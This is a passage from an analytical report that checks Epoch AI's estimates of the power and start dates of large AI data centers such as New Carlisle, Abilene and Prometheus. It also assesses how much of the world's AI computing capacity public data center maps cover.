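The analysts put the first 16 buildings at about 57 megawatts of IT power each and the next two at about 63. They used an air permit filed in May 2026 to estimate about 63 megawatts each for 14 more that Amazon has yet to complete. Epoch AI expects 32 buildings with 1,925 megawatts of IT power in total, or 72 megawatts of facility power per building at a peak PUE of 1.2. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports that Amazon plans 30 buildings drawing 2.2 gigawatts, or 73 megawatts per building. The closeness of the two per-building figures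 is reassuring, but it doesn't test Epoch AI's current projection, because Amazon's total was public before Epoch AI made it.

The analysts judge which buildings are running from their roofs, backup generators and the chimneys on top. They date the start of the first seven buildings to June 23, 2025, because the roofs had been complete for more than five months by then. In October the chief executive of Amazon Web Services told an interviewer that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI considers that number a good fit for seven buildings, at about 0.8 kilowatts of IT power per chip. The interview confirms that the buildings were running by October, but not that they started in June.

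The executive also named the state, which helped. Two weeks later, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Claude was running on 1 million Trainium2 chips spread over three states. An analyst who assigned them all to New Carlisle would have doubled the campus's estimated size.

The campus probably passed 1 gigawatt when buildings 12 to 16 started operating. A satellite image from February 9, 2026, showed that some of their generators were incomplete. Epoch AI chose March 23 as the starting date, based on how long earlier buildings had taken to start operating from a similar stage. Adding these buildings raised the estimate of IT power from 626 to 910 megawatts, which equals 1,092 megawatts of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

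Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also puts New Carlisle above 1 gigawatt in March 2026, based on its own analysis of satellite images. It says this was five times the capacity of Stargate Abilene at the time, but the comparison seems to use facility power for one site and IT power for the other. Measured the same way, New Carlisle was about four times as large as Abilene.

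The March date is uncertain because the peak PUE is an assumption. Cooling with outside air can use little electricity, so the true PUE could be below 1.10. If it is, 910 megawatts of computing equipment would not have brought the site to 1 gigawatt, and the site would have reached 1 gigawatt only when buildings 17 and 18 started, which Epoch AI dates to October 19. The January forecast was therefore most likely two months too early, but possibly nine.

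On December 23, 2025, the roofs of buildings 17 and 18 were almost complete, and the analysts assumed they would take another month. The roof rule adds five months to that, and an earlier version of Epoch AI's timeline had the buildings starting on June 21. But a new image on June 3 showed that generators and cooling equipment around them were still under construction, so the analysts added four months, which moved the start to October. They haven't published a later image showing the buildings finished, so the site's current figure of 1,037 megawatts includes about 127 megawatts that depend on this rule.

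### Fayetteville may never reach a gigawatt

Epoch AI was wrong about both the timing and the size of Microsoft's campus in Fayetteville, near Atlanta. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists 321 megawatts of IT power from October 2025, when the first two buildings were running. In February 2026 the fourth building seemed to have all its mechanical equipment, but there was still a lot of construction around it. In mid-May equipment still lay around the perimeter, which the analysts took to mean that Microsoft was testing the building's systems. They now give June 14 as the start date for the third and fourth buildings, three months later than forecast.

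Those two buildings brought the campus to 636 megawatts of IT power, or 763 to 890 megawatts of facility power. Even if facility power were 1.5 times IT power, it would be only 954 megawatts. Epoch AI projects no further growth.

The page doesn't explain why Fayetteville, which once looked close to 1 gigawatt, now falls well short. Epoch AI most likely lowered its estimate for the same four buildings, as it did for those at Microsoft's sister campus in Wisconsin. Two more buildings are under construction at Fayetteville and could take the site past 1 gigawatt, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

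Microsoft declined to tell The Wall Street Journal (2025) how much electricity the site would use, saying only that its whole Fairwater network was "multigigawatts".

### Prometheus waited for its power plants

RBN Energy reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised that a 1-gigawatt Prometheus would come online in 2026. The campus combines Meta's own data centers with leased ones, an arrangement that SemiAnalysis, quoted by ITPro, expected to help Meta expand faster. Some of the buildings are weatherproof tents, which can be built quickly.

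Meta planned to power many of the tents from two new 200-megawatt gas plants, Socrates South and Socrates North. Cleanview gives the third quarter of 2026 as the target for both. Five of the tents had complete roofs by January 18, 2026, so under the 150-day rule they should have been running by mid-June at the latest, but at the end of August they still had no power plant.

The best evidence of what was running comes from an infrared drone video of August 31, which Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* analyzes. At Socrates South, the running turbines had a combined nameplate capacity of 138.8 megawatts, or 69 percent of the plant's total. Four of the six tents next to the plant, or 67 percent, had bright roof vents. Epoch AI estimates that these four have 103 megawatts of IT power, which means a facility power of 124 to 144 megawatts, so the turbines could have supplied roughly what the tents needed.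 At Socrates North, a video from August 19 showed no turbines running.

Before it had this video, Epoch AI overestimated the computing capacity already operating at Prometheus by about 80 percent. A chart it published in mid-2026 showed the site with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s on May 28, more than any other AI data center in the world. The directory now gives 419,000 for that month and 536,000 for the end of August.

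Epoch AI had also counted buildings that did not belong in the total. According to its *Changelog*, an industry expert familiar with the project told the analysts that five of Meta's data centers there and the first tent were not part of the AI cluster. The analysts removed these buildings on April 10, 2026, which cut the expected final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. A satellite image alone could hardly have revealed the mistake, because the buildings were real Meta data centers.

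Epoch AI now estimates that the campus will have 676 megawatts of IT power from November 30, 2026, when it expects both gas plants to be fully operational. It expects three leased buildings to add 64 megawatts each, one in January, one in April and one in July 2027. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the first building would take the campus past 1 gigawatt, eight months later than forecast. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the campus would need all three buildings and would pass 1 gigawatt 14 months later than forecast. It would reach 1 gigawatt in November 2026 only if peak PUE were at least 1.48, near the top of Epoch AI's range.

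Meta could still claim to have kept Zuckerberg's promise by counting data centers that Epoch AI leaves out. The directory page cites no statement from Meta on how much power is in use.

### Abilene: the size of one building

The Abilene campus has eight similar buildings, so an error in the size of one affects the whole total. The developer Crusoe is building it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI doesn't list the six values, from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, behind its choice of 147, but published figures allow a similar comparison:

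| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's planned total | 1,200 MW / 8 | 150 MW |
| Crusoe's first phase | 206 MW / 2 × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Chip count | 50,000 × 1.9 kW × 1.14 × 1.4 | 152 MW |
| Substations | (200 MW + 1,000 MW) / 8 | 150 MW |
| Gas plant permit | 360 MW / 2 | 180 MW |

Crusoe knows the design better than any outsider, but its figures are plans, and they measure power in different ways. The company described the first two buildings as a 206-megawatt development, according to Lockwood. Eight buildings of that size would total 824 megawatts rather than 1,200. The totals agree only if 824 megawatts is IT power and 1,200 is facility power, which would imply a peak PUE of about 1.46, slightly above Epoch AI's default.

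Converge Digest repeats Crusoe's statement that each building can hold up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack with 72 processors, so this would literally mean up to 3.6 million processors in each building. Epoch AI reads it as 50,000 processors. The table uses the 1.9 kilowatts per processor implied by SpaceX's filing for Colossus 2. That filing came out after Epoch AI had chosen 147 megawatts, so this row can't be one of its original six sources.

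The substations are weaker evidence because a grid connection's capacity may be larger or smaller than the load it serves. The 200-megawatt substation dates from 2022, before Crusoe began the project, and Crusoe has since added a 1-gigawatt substation. Epoch AI considered the first sufficient for two buildings. But two 147-megawatt buildings would need 294 megawatts at full load, so either the gas turbines covered the difference or the buildings drew much less than their maximum.

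The highest value comes from the gas plant's capacity, which Cleanview puts at 360 megawatts based on permit documents. Epoch AI also cites an air permit application for the first two buildings, so dividing the plant's capacity between them is reasonable. However, according to an Oracle (2025) fact sheet, the plant will eventually provide backup power in place of diesel generators. A backup plant needs spare turbines, so its capacity is likely to exceed the load.

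Epoch AI also used the chillers around the buildings to estimate power, but that method is too imprecise to show which of the other values is right. With its usual error factor of 1.4, an estimate of 147 megawatts would have a range of 105 to 206, which includes all the other values, from 139 to 190. At Abilene, chillers are more useful for dating when a building could have started operating, since a building without them can't be running thousands of chips. Epoch AI's choice of 147 is close to the values from Crusoe's statements and the number of chips, and gives little weight to the highest values.

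On a September 10, 2026, call with investors, Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk said the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, representing 618 megawatts and 75 percent of the total. That is 103 megawatts per building, 2 percent less than the 105 megawatts of IT power Epoch AI had listed shortly before the call. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the whole campus from 843 to 824 megawatts on October 28, according to its revision log.

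Epoch AI deserves only modest credit for this result, because Crusoe had already published the same figure of 103 megawatts per building. Epoch AI did well to recognize it as IT power and not be misled by the larger figures.

### Abilene: which buildings were running

The July forecast matched the companies' schedule. In March 2025, Crusoe planned to have power at the first two buildings by mid-2025 and to complete all eight by mid-2026 (Raffetto, 2025, *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings*). In September, Oracle's fact sheet still gave mid-2026 for the remaining buildings. At about 147 megawatts per building, the campus would pass 1 gigawatt with the seventh.

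By the time Epoch AI made its forecast, there were signs that this schedule was optimistic. On September 30, 2025, Crusoe announced that the first phase was live. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts only the first building as operational then, because a satellite image showed neatly parked cars beside it but trucks and construction equipment beside the second. Oracle's fact sheet, dated a week before Crusoe's announcement, also described just one building as running. Epoch AI counts the second as operational from December 24, the completion date in a filing with Texas regulators, and an image from January supports this.

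The two buildings started about three and six months after Crusoe planned to have power there. Some of that gap may be the time between connecting a building to power and running its chips. But adding the same gap to mid-2026 would have given a date between October 2026 and January 2027, not July 2026.

In March 2026, Oracle said that two buildings at the Abilene campus were fully operational and the rest of the campus was progressing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Oracle soon added that Abilene "remains on schedule" and called any claim of a delay there inaccurate. Building permits had listed March as the completion date for the third and fourth buildings. In a satellite image from March 24, both looked finished but had fewer cars outside than the first two.

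The analysts initially counted these two buildings as running. On April 17, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which is consistent with only two buildings running. Epoch AI halved its figure to 0.3 gigawatts the next day, although the corrected text still described four of the eight buildings as operational. It also abandoned its original forecast for the campus, moving the expected date for the last two buildings from July to November.

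Epoch AI then added another month for the third and fourth buildings and estimated that they started on May 23. That may still have been too early, because Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, wrote that neither was online in June. If "delivered" meant ready to use, as Epoch AI assumes, both must have started by September 10.

Oracle's September figure shows that the July forecast was wrong. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 618 megawatts of IT power corresponds to 865 megawatts of facility power, and even at 1.5 to only 927 megawatts. One more building would take the site past 1 gigawatt, but Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings.

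Epoch AI based its November 1 estimate for the eighth building on a comparison of photographs. In March 2026, that building looked roughly as the third had in September 2025. Epoch AI reasoned that the third had started in April, seven months after the September image, so the eighth would also take seven months. But its timeline now has the third starting in late May, eight months after that image, which would move the estimate for the eighth to mid-November. If Cleanview is right that the third building wasn't online in June, the same comparison would give December or later.

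Even a building that has started operating may not run continuously. During its first winter, the Abilene site went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites.

### An earlier estimate for Abilene

In early 2025, Vladimir Nesov wrote on an online forum that he expected Abilene to have 400 to 600 megawatts of GB200 systems, with 200,000 to 300,000 processors, by the end of the year. It ended the year with two buildings, about 206 megawatts of IT power and 100,000 processors, so his estimate was too high by a factor of two to three. Oracle was still reporting two buildings in March 2026 and 200 megawatts in April, so this result doesn't depend on Epoch AI.

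Forecasting was difficult largely because it was unclear what the companies meant by a chip. In July 2024, Crusoe said each building could run 100,000 GPUs, but in March 2025 it said 50,000. A later post on the same forum suggested that the first figure came from counting the two pieces of silicon inside each processor separately. Lockwood also recorded a press report that Abilene would have only 64,000 processors by 2026. The post suggested that these might be groups of eight processors, which would bring the total to 512,000, reasonably close to the 400,000 that eight buildings could hold.

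The post estimated 100 to 115 megawatts per building and 800 to 920 megawatts for all eight, based on the new figure of 50,000 processors. Oracle's figures, disclosed 18 months later, were 103 and 824 megawatts, both within those ranges. The post's estimate was made without satellite images, by comparing Crusoe's statements and using industry estimates of the power each chip needs.

### Why the dates slipped

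Estimates of a building's size were more accurate than estimates of when it would start operating. The power needed by a building at Abilene depends mainly on its design, which was fixed by March 2025. Its starting date also depended on power plants, deliveries of equipment and months of testing. A delay in any of these can delay the whole building, but finishing one early rarely helps if the others aren't ready. Forecasts are therefore more likely to be too early than too late, and all five of these were too early.

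The analysts were also slow to notice the delays at Abilene and Prometheus, because finished buildings look much like operating ones. They made their corrections using Oracle's post for Abilene and thermal video for Prometheus.

The directory's current figures can obscure this uncertainty because they change automatically when a forecast date passes. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed IT power of 1,246 megawatts at Colossus 2, 1,037 at New Carlisle, 824 at Abilene, 676 at Prometheus and 636 at Fayetteville. The totals for New Carlisle, Abilene and Prometheus include buildings that Epoch AI added on estimated dates without publishing direct evidence that they had started. Readers have to check each site's notes to tell these buildings from those confirmed by a company or a thermal image.

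Companies also change their plans after construction begins. In September 2025, Oracle and OpenAI announced a possible 600-megawatt expansion next to the Abilene campus. Bloomberg and Reuters reported in March 2026 that the two companies had dropped it after long negotiations over financing and a change in what OpenAI needed. Microsoft then leased the space. *OpenAI, Oracle Cloud stop expanding further on Stargate data centre in Abilene* (Shih, 2026) gives the reported size of the lease as 700 megawatts. Epoch AI gives 900 megawatts and describes OpenAI's abandoned plan as an expansion of the site to 2.1 gigawatts.

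These figures may describe nearly the same project. Epoch AI's 900 megawatts is facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that means about 640 megawatts of computing equipment, which is between the other two figures.

The change didn't affect the July forecast, which depended only on the original eight buildings. But a forecast of 2.1 gigawatts for OpenAI at Abilene would have been wrong even if Crusoe built everything on time. Epoch AI now tracks the expansion as a separate Microsoft site, with its first computers due in September 2027. It had been watching the land since at least November 2025, but satellite images couldn't have shown that the tenant would change.

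## How much of the AI build-out the public maps cover

Estimating the world's total AI computing capacity, or how much electricity it uses, requires adding up many sites and allowing for those nobody has found. In early December 2026, Epoch AI's database listed 99 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that they held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

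### Dividing the map by the chips sold

No complete list of AI data centers exists to compare the database with. The analysts compare it with chip sales instead:

Coverage = computing capacity running at listed sites / computing capacity of all AI chips sold up to three months earlier

Epoch AI counted 5.2 million H100-equivalents running at listed sites on March 31, 2026, or 26 percent of the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025. The three months between those dates allow for delivery and installation. Readers can roughly reproduce the 5.2 million by adding up the site figures for March 31 in the accompanying data table, which gives about 4.9 million. Almost half of that total was at six sites: New Carlisle, Prometheus, Microsoft's campus near Atlanta, the two Colossus sites and a data center in Johor Bahru, Malaysia.

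Coverage has risen quickly. When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, its 13 sites had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then, a share Epoch AI rounded to 15 percent. An older Epoch AI database of chip clusters, which relied mainly on company statements and news reports, had reached a similar share with far more entries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that it covered 10 to 20 percent, and it now has more than 500 entries. A few very large sites can have more computing capacity than hundreds of ordinary ones.

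The same concentration slows further progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, coverage had reached 44 percent with 86 sites by September 16, 2026. The next 13 sites raised it by two percentage points. They were probably smaller than the earlier ones. Chip companies also sold more chips in the meantime, so the database has to keep adding sites to maintain its coverage.

### Why the interval is so wide

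Part of the uncertainty comes from the sales total, because chip companies seldom disclose how many chips they sell. Nvidia has disclosed more than the others. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI uses reported revenue to estimate how many chips of each type were sold. The total includes only chips from Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Google, Huawei and Nvidia, so chips from any other designer would make the true total larger and the coverage lower.

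The result also depends on the assumed three-month delay between a chip's sale and its first use. If chips typically take six months to start running, the March calculation should have used chips sold by September 2025. Epoch AI's November 2025 figure of about 15 million is close to that total, and dividing 5.2 million by it gives 35 percent instead of 26.

The capacity at the listed sites is also uncertain. For most sites, Epoch AI expects its estimate of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true figure 80 percent of the time. If the errors at different sites were unrelated, many would cancel out. By a rough calculation, the March total would then be within about 13 percent of the true figure 90 percent of the time, even though a few sites account for so much of it.

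The published interval is several times wider than that, so most of the uncertainty must come from the sales total or from errors that many sites share. The assumed mix of chips is a likely source of shared error. Modest errors in both the mapped capacity and the sales total are enough to explain the range. If each were wrong by a factor of 1.3, in opposite directions, the true coverage would be 27 or 78 percent.

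A mistake at one very large site can also noticeably change the total. The overestimate at Prometheus in May 2026 equaled more than 6 percent of everything Epoch AI had counted as running in March.

### Which sites are missing

Epoch AI mostly limits the database to data centers that started operating in 2024 or later, but the sales total also includes chips in older buildings. Coverage would therefore stay below 100 percent even if the analysts found every site they were looking for.

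Small sites are probably a large part of the rest. The analysts prioritize the largest data centers and acknowledge that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. In March, about 15 million H100-equivalents were missing from the map. A 100-megawatt site would hold about 72,000 H100-equivalents with the chips used in the first phase of Colossus 1, or 116,000 with those used in the first cluster at Colossus 2. The missing chips would fill 130 to 210 such sites, and many more if the typical missing site is smaller.

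Public records are also uneven, since only some local governments publish permits online and the rules differ even more between countries. Without permits, analysts can still study buildings under construction, but they learn much less about what a company plans to add. They may also never find the address of a site that news reports mention only vaguely.

The public maps can also miss AI chips in ordinary-looking buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans to count, but analysts can recognize it from above. An existing cloud data center with one hall filled with AI chips would be harder to spot, because its exterior may not change much.

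Coverage is thinner outside the United States, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites there to balance the map. Only three of the 86 sites it listed in September were in China, judging by Globaia's *The Build-out*, an online map that uses the same data. With so few sites, the database is a poor guide to China's total computing capacity, but this doesn't mean that a large share of the missing chips is there. Huawei's campus at Horinger, one of the country's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

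Satellite images alone are unlikely to fill these gaps. The Federation of American Scientists considers them poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even a very large one may look too generic to recognize unless an analyst already knows where it is. The federation describes automatic detection as still mostly conceptual.

### What the gaps do to totals

Adding up the listed sites underestimates the world total, and dividing the sum by the coverage corrects this only roughly. For December, 15.7 gigawatts divided by 0.46 is about 34 gigawatts of IT power worldwide. The ends of the coverage interval give 20 and 52 gigawatts.

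Even this range is probably too low, because Epoch AI measures coverage by computing capacity rather than power. The missing sites include older buildings, whose chips do less computing per watt. If the missing half of the world's computing capacity runs on older chips, it uses more than half of the electricity.

The average listed site has about 159 megawatts of IT power, but this is a poor guide to the typical AI data center because the analysts looked for the largest sites first. For the same reason, the gaps matter much less for identifying the largest site. Epoch AI thinks few unlisted sites are larger than those it has found, although it expects that its list is missing at least one site that was once the largest.

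### A count of US hyperscale data centers

Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), a Harvard-led team, tried to measure the electricity used by all the large data centers of cloud and internet companies in the United States, not only those used for AI. Their paper, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, started with 675 facilities listed by Baxtel, a commercial directory. They matched the addresses to building outlines on OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain, and checked the buildings in aerial and satellite images. They kept 403 that operated between May 2024 and April 2025.

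The researchers built a model to predict a facility's power from its floor area, climate and grid region, but they needed it for only six sites. Baxtel provided power figures for the other 397. Leaving out those six sites changes the estimated total electricity use by about 1 percent.

Floor area is a weak guide to power. In repeated tests on facilities it had not been trained on, the model's predictions were off by about 10 megawatts on average, while the average facility in the study has a capacity of 40 megawatts. The error would be far larger at the newest AI sites. The study's 403 facilities average about 1,600 watts per square meter. At that density, a million-square-foot warehouse like the one at Colossus 2 would draw about 150 megawatts, less than a quarter of the 686 megawatts of facility power estimated for that site in April 2026.

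Guidi and colleagues estimated annual electricity use by multiplying capacity by the share of it that a facility draws on average. They tried four shares, from 48 to 70 percent, which gave totals of 68 to 99 terawatt-hours. An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, used only 66.3 percent and gave 93.66 terawatt-hours. The later version uses 58 percent as its central case, which gives 82 terawatt-hours, an eighth less than the earlier estimate for the same number of facilities.

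The study's coverage estimate depends on the same assumption. The researchers used a report by the International Energy Agency to estimate that US hyperscale data centers consumed about 120 terawatt-hours in 2024, and concluded that their sample represented 56 to 82 percent of that total. This range isn't comparable with Epoch AI's interval because it reflects only the choice of load. Assuming a higher load for the same buildings raises the estimated coverage.

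The 272 sites excluded from the study appear to differ from those included. If they had the same average capacity, all 675 would use about 137 terawatt-hours in the central case, more than the 120 available. The excluded sites may be smaller, the directory may include some that were not yet running, or the true load may be lower than 58 percent.

The study was especially likely to miss new buildings. Its building outlines date from March 2024, before the study period began, so a data center finished later might have had no outline to match. Guidi and colleagues acknowledge that some facilities may be too new for the maps and images they used. This affects AI sites in particular because so many of them are new. The study also can't distinguish AI from other computing.

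The two databases show different geographies. Virginia has 142 of the 403 hyperscale facilities in the Harvard-led study, or 35 percent, but only seven of Epoch AI's 99 sites. Texas has 5 percent of the hyperscale facilities and 15 percent of Epoch AI's sites. Some of the difference arises because the Harvard-led study lists individual facilities, while Epoch AI treats buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center. Much of it probably reflects companies building AI campuses where they can get land and power quickly. But AI chips installed in Virginia's existing cloud buildings would produce the same pattern, and neither database would reliably show them.

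The public maps also leave out on-site power plants. Guidi and colleagues assign each facility the average mix of power plants in its grid region, which for the Tennessee Valley Authority's region is 47.6 percent fossil fuel, 41.7 percent nuclear and 10.7 percent renewable. They would assign this mix to any data center in Memphis, even one running mainly on its own gas turbines, as Colossus 1 was for much of the study period.

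### One estimate under several names

Several other public sources reuse Epoch AI's figures, so they don't independently confirm them. Globaia says on its map that it does this. The Federation of American Scientists' study examines only two sites, Ajman and Colossus 1, and takes its power estimate for Colossus 1 from Epoch AI's calculations. The study supports the claim that outsiders can recognize turbines, substations and cooling equipment, but it doesn't estimate how many data centers exist.

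| Source | What it counts | How it finds sites | Where its power figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 99 AI data centers worldwide | News, company statements, other databases, satellite images | Cooling equipment, chips, permits, company figures |
| Guidi and colleagues | 403 US hyperscale facilities | Baxtel's directory | Baxtel for 397, a model for six |
| Federation of American Scientists | Two case studies | Sites already known | Epoch AI for Colossus 1, Khazna for Ajman |
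| Globaia | 86 AI data centers worldwide | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |

The website gentic.news credits the federation with figures that aren't in the federation's study. It says the federation found 37 new AI data centers under construction in 12 countries, with a total capacity of more than 48 gigawatts. That is over twice the combined facility power of Epoch AI's 99 sites, which is 20.4 gigawatts.

Copying can also spread small errors. The data table that Epoch AI published with a chart in June 2026 contains an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities", with the same figures as Google's Omaha campus. Anyone who added up the whole table would have counted Omaha twice. This would have raised the March total by only about 1 percent, but someone who got the figures secondhand might have no way to notice.

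The Harvard-led study doesn't appear to use Epoch AI's data, so it is a more independent source. It relies instead on data from Baxtel, which employs one of the study's authors. Baxtel says its researchers verify every entry using news, satellite images, contact with operators and facility audits. A data-use agreement prevents the team from publishing the sites' names and coordinates, so outsiders can't compare its power figures with Epoch AI's for individual sites. SemiAnalysis's database would allow a wider comparison, but only for paying customers.

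Cleanview offers a better check at some campuses because it studies the power plants beside them, using permit documents and its own reading of satellite images. Its turbine count at Southaven didn't depend on Epoch AI's count of cooling fans. At Abilene, however, Cleanview and Epoch AI have both used permit documents for the gas plant, so they could agree there because they read the same application. Tracking on-site power also can't show the size of a campus that takes all its electricity from the grid.

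Sources that estimate power separately may still rely on the same information to find sites. For example, Epoch AI learned of Google's Goodnight campus in Texas from the data company Aterio, and both Epoch AI and Baxtel follow the news. A data center that reporters and directories have all overlooked is therefore probably missing from all of these maps, so their agreement about known sites doesn't show how many others exist.
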